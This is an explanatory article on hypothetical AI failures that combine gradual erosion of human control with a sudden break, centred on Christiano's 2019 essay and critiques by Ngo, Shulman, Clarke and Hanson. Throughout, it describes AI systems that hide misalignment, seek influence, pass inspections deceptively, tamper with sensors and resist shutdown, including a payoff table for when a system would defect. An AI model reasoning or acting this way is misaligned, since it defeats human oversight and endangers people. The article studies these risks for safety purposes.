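# AI failure scenarios that combine gradual erosion with a sudden loss of control

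## What a slow-then-sudden AI failure is

A slow-then-sudden AI failure is a hypothetical catastrophe with two stages. In the first, the erosion phase, companies, governments and armies spend years handing more and more of their work to AI systems that pursue imperfect measures of what people want. Human influence over events shrinks, though life may still look normal or even prosperous. In the second, the break, people lose their remaining control over a short period and cannot win it back.

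Since 2019 a handful of researchers have published scenarios roughly like this. Most are essays or short stories with few numbers and no experiments, so readers have to judge them by their reasoning and by whether real AI systems behave as the authors assume.

"Control" often has a loose meaning in this literature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control gradually, and they can lose it without any AI system gaining it. For example, a city whose automated supply chain collapses has lost control of its food even if no machine has taken control of anything.

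Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, borrow a further distinction from the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of AI risks. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems bypass or oppose human oversight. The erosion phase is close to the passive kind, and most versions of the break are active. The match is rough, since a break could also come from many automated systems failing together without opposing anyone. Uuk and colleagues' review excludes passive loss of control, so it is far more relevant to the break than to the erosion.

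### Misalignment and proxies

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned system in check, so misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control.

Misalignment often comes from using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose a mayor wants less crime and judges the police chief by the number of crimes that people report. At first the chief sends out more patrols, burglaries fall, and so does the number of reports. Once further real reductions become hard, the chief finds easier ways to lower the number. Officers record burglaries as lost property, or keep victims waiting until they give up and go home. Reported crime keeps falling even as actual crime rises. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being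 a good measure once people make it a target. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the essay that opened this line of work, uses the gap between reported and actual crime as one of its examples. Christiano worries that machine learning will widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people care about, because it can try vastly more strategies than any police chief.

Training can produce such gaps in two ways. Engineers choose a scoring rule, and a learning algorithm adjusts the AI system until it scores well. They do not write out a modern system's behaviour line by line. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the gap between the scoring rule and what the programmers want the outer alignment problem. The police chief's case is an example. The inner alignment problem is the gap between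 the scoring rule and the goal that the trained system ends up pursuing.

The paper's example of an inner failure is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in every training maze, so nobody can tell from the scores which goal the agent has learned. In a new maze with blue doors and a red object that isn't a door, it may navigate competently to the red object instead of a door. The paper limits the inner problem to systems that search internally for whatever does well on some objective, which not every trained system does.

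In accounts of slow-then-sudden failure, the gradual erosion tends to come from outer alignment failures, and the sudden loss of control often comes from inner ones, in which a system with its own goal scores well only until doing so no longer serves that goal.

### The treacherous turn and the speed of takeoff

Inner misalignment is much more worrying because it might not always show up in testing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, from which *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* is excerpted. In a scenario he called the treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak, cooperates more as it gets smarter, and then strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

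An AI can turn on people suddenly after a long period of deceit, but Bostrom also described a turn that needs no deceit beforehand. In his example, a system's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, its best available method is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. Only its options have changed, not its goal, so a proxy that served people well for years can suddenly stop doing so.

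How much time people have to notice anything depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book, sets out the equation behind his argument:

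rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and the AI would start doing the work itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

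Grace did not think the argument held. She most doubted the assumption that growth would turn explosive early, or else that AI would soon supply most of the effort behind its own improvement. She argued that this feedback can be weak. If Google makes its search tool 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement.

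A takeoff lasting days would leave no time for a long erosion between human-level AI and the final loss of control. Christiano accepts this, and if takeoff is fast enough, he expects something more like the older picture of a sudden takeover.

### The sudden takeover

In that older picture, a single system surprises its makers and quickly wins. Bostrom's version starts slowly. Driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires on civilians, engineers improve the machines, accidents become rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new, more general system in a sealed environment, are satisfied with its behavior, and release it. People grow more trusting during this long prelude, but they stay in charge until the day of the release, so it is not an erosion phase.

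Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a stark version of this scenario in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first posted in 2022. In it, a misaligned system hides its misalignment until it is nearly certain to win. As a minimum example of what such a system could do, Yudkowsky imagines it emailing DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribing or persuading someone to mix the results. The mixture builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. His argument depends mainly on what he calls the "first critical try". He argues that engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but that nobody would survive to learn from the first failure at a dangerous level of ability.

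Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the case in a 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that even an AI only as capable as a moderately gifted human genius would beat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without rest. They do not claim to know how it would win. Similarly, a spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves.

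This picture often goes with an "all or nothing" view of the future, in which either alignment fails and humanity loses its power for good, or alignment succeeds and people use AI to solve everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the view that name and argues against it.

### Two forerunners

The idea of gradual failure predates Christiano's essay. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into something greater. In a shriek, they develop into something greater but achieve only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilization arises but changes gradually and irrevocably until the things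 we value have vanished or nearly vanished. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs.

Bostrom's main whimper still involves machine minds. They could reproduce almost instantly, so selection among them would run far faster than it does among humans. Those that spent resources on "hobbies", meaning anything less than fully productive, would lose ground to those that did not. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned and only shrink as a share of the whole; otherwise they would probably die out. A society that subsidised its hobbyists would eventually lose to societies that did not, so Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a single decision-maker at the top, such as a democratic world government. The scenario contains no sudden break, but he warned that near-term choices could settle the outcome long before it arrived,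 because the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

Scott Alexander's 2016 blog post *Ascended Economy?* describes a similar drift in a single company, which makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a program. Later, a fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. Each replacement makes business sense, but by the end no human purpose is left in the company.

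Alexander himself objected that companies exist because somebody wants what they sell, so humans ought to remain the final customers and shareholders. He could imagine humans dropping out only by accident, for instance if a firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that uses mining robots to produce steel came to trade only with each other, or if small distortions added up across a hundred layers of companies serving companies. He also didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario therefore depends on the slower takeoff that Bostrom considered less likely.

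### Erosion, threshold, break

In slow-then-sudden accounts, this kind of drift ends abruptly. The erosion first crosses a threshold, after which people could no longer recover from a serious failure. The break itself can come years later. For example, a chemical plant might automate its controls and let its operators go one by one. It crosses the threshold when the last person who can run it by hand retires, because it can no longer survive a software failure. The software may not fail for another three years.

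Classifications of AI risk tend to put the two halves under different headings. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, place the treacherous turn under misalignment and gradual harms such as human dependence on AI under systemic risks, though they add that most real risks will combine several kinds. An author who joins the halves takes on a larger burden of explanation, which comes down to four questions:

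1. What drives the erosion? Bad proxies are one candidate, and competition that punishes whoever keeps people in charge is another.
2. Why does nobody correct it? People do sometimes notice bad measures and replace them.
3. What triggers the break? It could be an outside shock or a decision by the AI systems themselves.
4. Why can people not undo it? Societies recover from blackouts, crashes and wars.

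It is hard to explain both why nobody corrected the AI systems and what triggered the break. If the systems behave so well that nobody sees a reason to step in, the author has to explain why they suddenly stop, whereas if small failures come first, the difficulty is explaining why people ignored the warnings. The last question is what separates a break from an ordinary disaster. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Charlotte Stix and colleagues that reserves the term "strict" loss of control for cases that are both severe and hard to interrupt.

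Some evidence on these questions now comes from language-model agents, which plan and act through software tools over many steps. No useful agents of this kind existed when Christiano wrote in 2019. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the report's concern that the greater autonomy of these agents makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

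In 2021, Christiano published a second story, in which reports stay good until AI systems seize the sensors. Andrew Critch wrote about competing automated companies and armies, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote about damage that accumulates until a triggering event causes collapse. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario forecast, describes a betrayal after a period of trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through gradual erosion, without any coordinated grab for power.

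| Account | Erosion phase | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | No; trust grows but people stay in charge | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | No | Yes |
| Alexander, 2016 | Yes | Possible, but not part of the main story |
| Christiano, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano, 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Critch | Yes | In some of the stories |
| Kasirzadeh | Yes | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | Not needed |
| *AI 2027* | Brief | Yes |

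## Christiano's 2019 account of measurable goals and correlated breakdown

Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like* in March 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. He had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI. By the time of Filan (2021), an interview about bad AI scenarios, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center.

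The essay describes what would probably go wrong if nobody solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. But Christiano said in the comments that his median outcome was one in which people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Six months later, in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, he told Bergal (2019) why he was relatively hopeful.

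Part I of the essay describes the gradual erosion, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". Part II explains what causes the sudden loss of control, which he calls "going out with a bang".

### Why trial and error favours what people can measure

Christiano opens with the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. That person can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. The helper has to understand the question. Similarly, it is easier to make people feel less uncertain than to increase their knowledge, and easier to make them richer on paper than to give them more control over real resources.

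Tobias Baumann, a commenter, asked why AI would make this old human problem worse, since a generally intelligent system could also pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly works by trying things and doing more of what succeeds, and that he was describing what was most likely to go wrong with it. He agreed that the problem was not inherent to AI.

Christiano argued in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021) that competition then spreads the pursuit of measurable goals. Firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of goals, and the ones with measurable goals are more successful, so they come to control a growing share of resources. Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that pursuing bad measures backfires. A company that maximises revenue growth, for example, is more likely to go bankrupt than one that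 seeks sustainable growth. Christiano answered that making money and surviving over the long term are easy to measure too. That is a good answer for companies, but it weakens his claim, since a company sometimes survives by giving customers what they want.

### How the proxies come apart

In Part I, people try to harness this power by giving AI systems proxies for what they care about, and the proxies gradually stop working:

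- **Corporations** use profit as the measure of value to consumers. Eventually most of it comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- **Investors** own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Eventually their advisers just manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect.
- **Police** drive down complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually they do so by hiding their failures and coercing citizens.
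- **Legislation** looks as though it addresses real problems. Eventually it does so by damaging people's ability to notice problems at all.

The investors are the most worrying case, because people could easily assume that owning AI will keep them in charge of it.

For a while, people can spot these failures and fix them. Suppose a regulator finds that an insurer's sales system misleads pensioners, and bans the practice. As the economy gets more complicated, human officials can no longer work out what to ban, so the regulator trains an AI system to write the rules. But it has to train that system on a proxy for good rules, such as fewer complaints from pensioners, so the fix now depends on a proxy too. In the end, Christiano writes, large attempts at reform run into the combined opposition of "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". He argues for the earlier steps but mostly asserts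 this last one, without explaining why so many systems with different goals would all resist reform when some of them might profit from exposing the others.

There may also never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense it, and populist movements push for poorly targeted reforms. A state that slows down sharply falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people are unsure, partly because everyone does get richer for a while and partly because looking prosperous is one of the systems' goals. In the short term, the loss of control resembles corporate lobbying or an ordinary principal-agent problem. The economist Robin Hanson used this comparison to criticize the essay.

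Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on *What failure looks like*, asked whether it was a forecast or a description of the present. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected people to avoid the Part I scenario by default, because AI could improve human reasoning as well as compete with it. In 2021 Christiano accepted that people might benefit enormously from AI, but he was concerned about their share of influence. He argued that human reasoning, now almost the only thing that steers the future, would lose ground to automated reasoning even if it improved in absolute terms.

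### From short tasks to long ones

Part I also doesn't explain why a system trained on short tasks would still pursue measurable results on longer ones. Developers need feedback to train a system, and they can't run a thirty-year experiment thousands of times, so they have to train on shorter tasks and hope that the system also does well on longer ones. Christiano later called this gap the key point, and said in the comments on Ngo's post that his essay had "glossed over" it.

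Ngo objected that some measurements are too expensive to use in training but can still be used to check a system after deployment. For example, a city might train a policing system on weekly complaints, and pay every two years for a survey about crimes that residents never reported. A system that had learned to suppress complaints would not have been trained to fool the survey, so the survey should reveal the suppression.

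Christiano expected the difference between the two kinds to be small. He thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans for training, and he expected developers to select systems that did well on the expensive checks too. In the policing example, complaints and surveys are both measurements, but what residents want is not a measurement and is hard even to define.

They also disagreed about what motivations training would produce. Ngo thought it would tend to produce a general motivation to follow instructions. Christiano thought it could just as naturally produce a motivation to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly, which is much closer to the police chief's attitude to crime reports. He called the general question of how training carries over to new conditions "wide open", so Part I depends on a link that he assumed in 2019 but called only plausible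 in 2021.

### How training could select for influence

Part II starts from the fact that some things tend to expand their own influence, such as living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once they appear, they tend to spread unless competition or deliberate effort stops them. Christiano argues that training can produce AI systems like this even though nobody asks for them:

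1. Training tries out a huge number of policies, meaning patterns of behaviour that a system could follow, and keeps the ones that score well.
2. As AI improves, some policies will include a detailed understanding of the world and the ability to adapt their behaviour to reach a goal.
3. If such a policy aims at influence, it will do well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.
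4. Its scores are therefore as good as those of a policy that sincerely pursues the intended goal, and training may keep either one.

One reader, Erich Grunewald, thought this sounded circular and asked why training that rewards high scores would favour influence. Christiano replied with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that it needs good training scores to get paperclips later, and then get good scores. Training would keep the policy because of its scores, and would preserve its desire for paperclips as a result.

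This is a version of the inner alignment problem, but it is harder to detect than in the maze example, where a single blue door exposes the problem. An influence-seeking system has a reason to behave well in every test people might use to judge it.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed to an AI system that had learned to collect power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of completing the race properly. He argued that if gaining influence were a good strategy for almost any goal, the system should have raced properly so that its makers would trust it and leave it running. Christiano answered that he was more worried about selection and chance producing influence-seeking behaviour inside a system than about a system being given a goal and working out that influence would help.

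The four steps show that training might fail to remove influence-seeking policies, but not how often such policies arise, and Christiano says he doesn't know. They might be common because influence is useful for many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training gradually modifies policies that already work rather than picking them at random, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to earn good scores.

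Christiano found this only partly reassuring. If a system became that sophisticated while its understanding of the goal was still imperfect, seeking influence slightly more would raise its score just as well as understanding the goal slightly better. Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking may take extra computation, so developers could suppress some of it by rewarding systems that compute less.

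Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. Researchers can now look for such behaviour in language models.

### Why immune systems fail

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour "immune systems". They work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge or understanding over the system it is checking.

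Suppose a group of hospitals gives more responsibility to whichever diagnostic systems seem honest to its inspectors. Seeming honest is then the best way for an influence-seeking system to gain responsibility. A careless test could make matters worse, because an influence-seeking system would try hard to pass it and an honest one might not. Once the diagnostic systems can outthink the human inspectors, the hospitals need AI inspectors. But training produced those too, so some of them may also be influence-seeking.

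Christiano thought developers might help prevent influence-seeking from emerging if they built systems from parts that people understand better, instead of training whole systems purely on their final results. If it emerged anyway, a messy economy of many interacting systems would give it more opportunities to spread.

The argument is strong when humans inspect much cleverer systems, but weaker when AIs do the inspecting, because it assumes that an inspector has to be as sophisticated as the system it inspects. Christiano gave a reason to doubt that assumption in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He said that most ways for AI systems to tamper with cameras and other sensors would pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

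### When cooperation stops paying

At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful, such as by making money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists attempts to shut it down.

People know about the danger in general terms but don't act because they can't tell how large the risk is and because prevention may be expensive. They may need a clear warning, such as a medium-sized failure, before they can organise a response, but they may never see one if they are good at stopping small failures early.

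Meanwhile, society grows so dependent on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure. Christiano argues that influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from such a failure than from continuing to behave well.

He gives no numbers, but a simple illustration with invented ones shows how the switch works. Suppose a system gets 4 units of influence if it keeps cooperating. If it defects and humans do not recover, it gets 10 units. If humans do recover, they shut it down and it gets nothing. Call the chance of recovery *r*. On average, defecting gives the system:

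10 × (1 − *r*)

This is more than 4 when *r* is below 0.6, so the system defects once the chance of recovery falls below 60%.

| Chance that humans recover | Average influence from defecting | Influence from cooperating | System's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 4 | Cooperate |
| 75% | 2.5 | 4 | Cooperate |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | Defect |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | Defect |

The system has the same goal in every row, and only human dependence on automation changes. People who watched the system cooperate for ten years, while the chance of recovery fell from 95% to 75%, would have learned nothing about what it would do at 50%.

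A war could cause that last drop in a week. Christiano expects the break to come during a conflict, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is probably when recovery would first become impossible. The shock could also start the failures. A few automated systems could go wrong and worsen the disturbance, exposing more systems to conditions unlike their training and causing them to go wrong too. Frightened people could also make mistakes.

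This description mixes systems that defect because it benefits them with systems that malfunction in unfamiliar conditions. Malfunctions could cause a terrible disaster even without influence-seeking, but people can usually rebuild after a disaster. Christiano thinks the breakdown he describes would be permanent because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

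He also describes a version with no visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government offices automate, their leaders depend on machinery they don't understand. One day a military leader gives an order and nothing happens. The leaders panic and order a strong response, but that order goes through the same machinery and may fail too. Influence-seeking systems could also take over legally or by manipulation.

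### Whether the systems would defect together

Ngo doubted the switch in incentives when he first commented on *What failure looks like*. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another and prevent it. In the illustration, a system that got 8 units from cooperating would not defect until the chance of recovery fell below 20%. Ngo compared the situation to that of world leaders, arguing that the world might not recover if they all launched coups at once, but that this doesn't make such an event likely.

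Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. Most leaders today would gain little from a coup, so they don't launch one. AI systems might gain a lot, because they might expect to lose their influence to people eventually if they cooperate, or to seize human property in the chaos if they defect. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

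Each system also has to guess what the others will do. People will almost certainly recover if one system defects alone, but they may not if half the economy's automated systems defect. A visible shock such as a war might solve this problem by showing every system at once that it is time to defect, although Christiano doesn't make this point. A commenter called niplav described the bang as a "collective treacherous turn" and was sceptical of it because systems would be tempted to move early to get ahead of the others, which would give people a chance to respond.

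Ngo returned to the essay a year or so later, looking for examples of influence-seeking systems to quote, and found it too vague. He asked whether the AI systems would need to control armies before a failure became irrecoverable, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from targeting them one at a time. He lowered his confidence in the scenario. His complaint is fair, because the breakdown depends on a point of no return, and Christiano assumes that society will reach it without explaining how anyone could tell.

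### The argument about robot armies

The longest argument in the comments was about what the catastrophe would look like. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, complained that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking robot armies would not seize control of the world. He thought any effective army would be robotic by then, so whichever systems controlled it could take everything from humanity.

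Shulman's evidence was a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews described Part I as a story of human irrelevance, and Part II as a breakdown of society after which persuasive machines go on giving people advice. Shulman said that Matthews had taken "influence" to mean influence over other people, like a founder winning over investors. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake, and said control of the military was a central example of what he meant. He also said the real danger was conflict between people and much more capable systems, whereas Matthews had suggested it was AI getting worse at its assigned task.

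But Christiano did not want to make the army central to the story. He expected failure soon after it became possible, well before machines could defeat a united humanity. He thought describing a straightforward war would make unity look like a solution, when it would only delay failure. He conceded that "lots of obvious destruction", his phrase for the result of the bang, was an understatement.

Christiano thought Part I was different. If the only problem was choosing the right goals, developers could probably build systems that actually avoided killing people, such as systems that take actions leading to videos people rate as acceptable. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about AI systems that would tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that in the most realistic failures, people would come close to success and would at least avoid anything so blatant for a long time.

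Christiano also admitted that Part I was misleading about time. He had focused on the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster, which might seem very short to an onlooker. He suggested that a robot takeover might follow about a year after things went badly wrong. He argued that if someone has built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. On this view, society may take many years to become dependent on AI, but the period in which people still live normally after losing the ability to control society's direction could be brief.

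Shulman thought this middle stage was unstable anyway. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost everything else. The commenter SoerenMind replied that a slightly misaligned system might also aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, unless people could check its solutions.

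In July 2020 Ben Pace posted a digest that cut the essay to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth. Its headings were "failure by loss of control" for Part I and "failure by enemy action" for Part II. Some readers disliked the second heading because "enemy" suggested hostile people or machines that hate humans, while Christiano was concerned about AI systems that developers had misaligned by accident.

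### What would make the erosion permanent

The scenario in Part I doesn't require anyone to die, so it is a permanent catastrophe only if people can never change course. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, pointed out that Christiano's essay does little to explain why they couldn't. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could stop people from changing course and looked for historical examples of them.

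| Mechanism | Why people do not change course | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up AI falls behind rivals who keep it | Climate change, the spread of farming, the colonisation of New Zealand |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from AI lobby against limits on it | Climate change |
| Genuine ambiguity | Measured results look good, so critics have little evidence to show | Climate change, New Zealand |
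| Dependency | People lose the skills they would need to replace AI | Farming |
| Opposition | AI systems deceive people or resist changes to their goals | New Zealand |

New Zealand is the closest match. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, which they knew would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once they were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. This also looks much like the switch in incentives in Part II, since the British traded while trade served them best and used force when they were strong enough.

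Clarke called the precedents far from decisive. The mechanisms operated in all of them, and Clarke left the search for cases in which they didn't to future work. In the climate case, the lasting damage comes from physics, and no one is resisting a correction. Shah liked the New Zealand comparison and thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect permanence.

Clarke also described CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and judge officers. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually caught the manipulation, but Clarke worried that it would be harder to catch in machine-learning systems, which are difficult to interpret. Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so the worry applies mainly where one system replaces a whole institution.

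It is also unclear how bad the permanent world would be. Clarke's possibilities ranged from humans slowly dying out, much as insect species do now, to people leading worthwhile lives with AI systems whose proxies turned out to be roughly right. Clarke thought Christiano had in mind a world that was better than today's but in which human values were only one force among many.

Christiano later said that he saw the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. In the comments on Ngo's post, he added that the whimper might well end abruptly, when people finally tried to replace their AI systems and failed. It would not end that way if people were too disorganised even to resist, which he thought might be the most likely failure.

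## The objection from the economics of delegation

Christiano wrote that the loss of control would at first look like an ordinary principal-agent problem. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to managers and patients do to surgeons. In both cases the agent knows more than the principal and may want something different. Economists have studied these relationships closely since the 1970s, and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2019 blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that their findings count against Christiano's scenario.

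Years earlier, Hanson had argued similarly against Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden takeover. He said research on economic growth was evidence against it, because most innovations have been small and have come from many industries and places. He later used research on delegation to argue against Christiano.

### Hanson's argument

Any agent that uses real resources must be paid. Some agents earn more than the minimum needed to hire them, because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything they know and do. Economists call the extra an agency rent. A mechanic collects one when he bills for a part he never fitted. The principal can also lose without the agent gaining, which Hanson calls agency failure. For example, a surgeon who orders a pointless scan for fear of blame may gain nothing while wasting the patient's time.

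Hanson reads Christiano's scenario as an agency failure on a huge scale, with people as the principals and AI systems as the agents. He argues that rents and failures probably grow roughly in line with the value of the activity. Suppose a fund manager makes 100 for a family, and 10 is lost to padded fees and careless choices. If a better manager makes 1,000, Hanson would expect about 100 to be lost, leaving the family with about 900 instead of 90. For Christiano to be right, losses would have to grow so much faster than gains that better AI left people catastrophically worse off.

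Hanson knew of no research showing that delegation gets harder when agents are smarter, all else equal. Economists have found that it gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are a noisier guide to effort, when agents are more unusual, and when agents can coordinate more easily. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents in those models are usually modest.

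Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It isn't obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable adviser, or when all available advisers become more capable. It is even less obvious that the child does as badly as possible when the advisers are as clever as possible, and Hanson suspected the opposite.

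He concluded that it was up to Christiano to explain why AI agents would be so different from the agents in the 234,000 papers that Google Scholar then listed under "principal-agent". He also thought that even if the problem was real, it was too early to work on it, just as it would have been too early to worry about nuclear weapons in the year 1000. This second argument is much weaker now that companies sell AI agents that researchers can study.

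### Where a rent comes from

Hanson's post has no equations, but a standard model shows what makes a rent large or small. Suppose a museum owner hires a night guard. Patrolling properly costs the guard effort worth *c*. The owner can't see whether he patrols, only whether the month passes without a theft. The chance of a theft-free month is *pH* if he patrols and *pL* if he sleeps. The guard has no savings, so the owner can't fine him and can only pay him a bonus *w* after a theft-free month and nothing after a theft.

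The guard will patrol if it pays at least as well as sleeping:

*pH* × *w* − *c* ≥ *pL* × *w*

The smallest bonus that achieves this is:

*w* = *c* / (*pH* − *pL*)

The guard's rent is his average pay minus the cost of his effort:

*pH* × *w* − *c* = *pL* × *c* / (*pH* − *pL*)

This equals *pL* × *w*, the average amount he would collect by sleeping. The owner has to leave him at least that much, or he will sleep. The table gives the results when *c* is 1 and *pH* is 0.9.

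| Chance of a theft-free month if the guard sleeps | Bonus | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

A month without a theft is good evidence that the guard was awake if the district is rough. In a quiet district, most months pass without a theft anyway, so the owner learns little from the result and has to pay much more for the same work.

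The formulas contain no term for how clever the guard is, which fits Hanson's claim. But cleverness can affect the guard's rent through *pL*. A guard who learns to replace stolen vases with good copies will have a clean record whether or not he patrols, so his rent goes up. Hanson's claim is about smarter agents with everything else equal, which isn't the case when an AI system gets better at producing good-looking results.

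The model also limits how much the owner can lose. When *pL* is 0.7, patrolling raises the chance of a theft-free month by only 0.2, and the owner has to pay 4.5 for it, which is worthwhile only if a theft-free month is worth at least 22.5 to him. Otherwise he does better to pay no bonus and let the guard sleep. This is wasteful when a theft-free month is worth between 5 and 22.5, because patrolling would then be worth its real cost of 1. But the waste is modest, because the guard can only patrol or sleep and can't steal the collection. Economists find modest losses partly because they usually give agents such a short list of options.

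Fines can remove the rent entirely. If the guard has savings, the owner can fine him 3.5 after a theft and pay him 1.5 after a theft-free month. The gap between the two outcomes is still 5, so he still patrols, but his average pay falls to 1, which just covers his effort. Competition can also remove the rent, because guards with savings would pay up to 3.5 to get the job.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson wrote in a long reply to Hanson that agents *will* earn rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. In 2020, soon after they published it, Wei Dai asked them why competing agents wouldn't accept lower and lower wages until no rent was left. They changed "will" to "could", though they thought real markets were almost never competitive enough to remove rents completely.

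The guard example suggests that each side was partly right. Guards without savings can't compete the rent away, because one who accepts a smaller bonus will go to sleep. Most AI systems are in the same position because they own nothing, but the companies that supply them have assets, and a customer can insist that those companies pay for failures. Copying an AI system is also much cheaper than training another guard, so a customer can run several copies on the same task and compare their work. This helps less if the copies share faults or cooperate with one another, and Hanson himself lists easier coordination among the things that make delegation harder.

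### When nobody can enforce the contract

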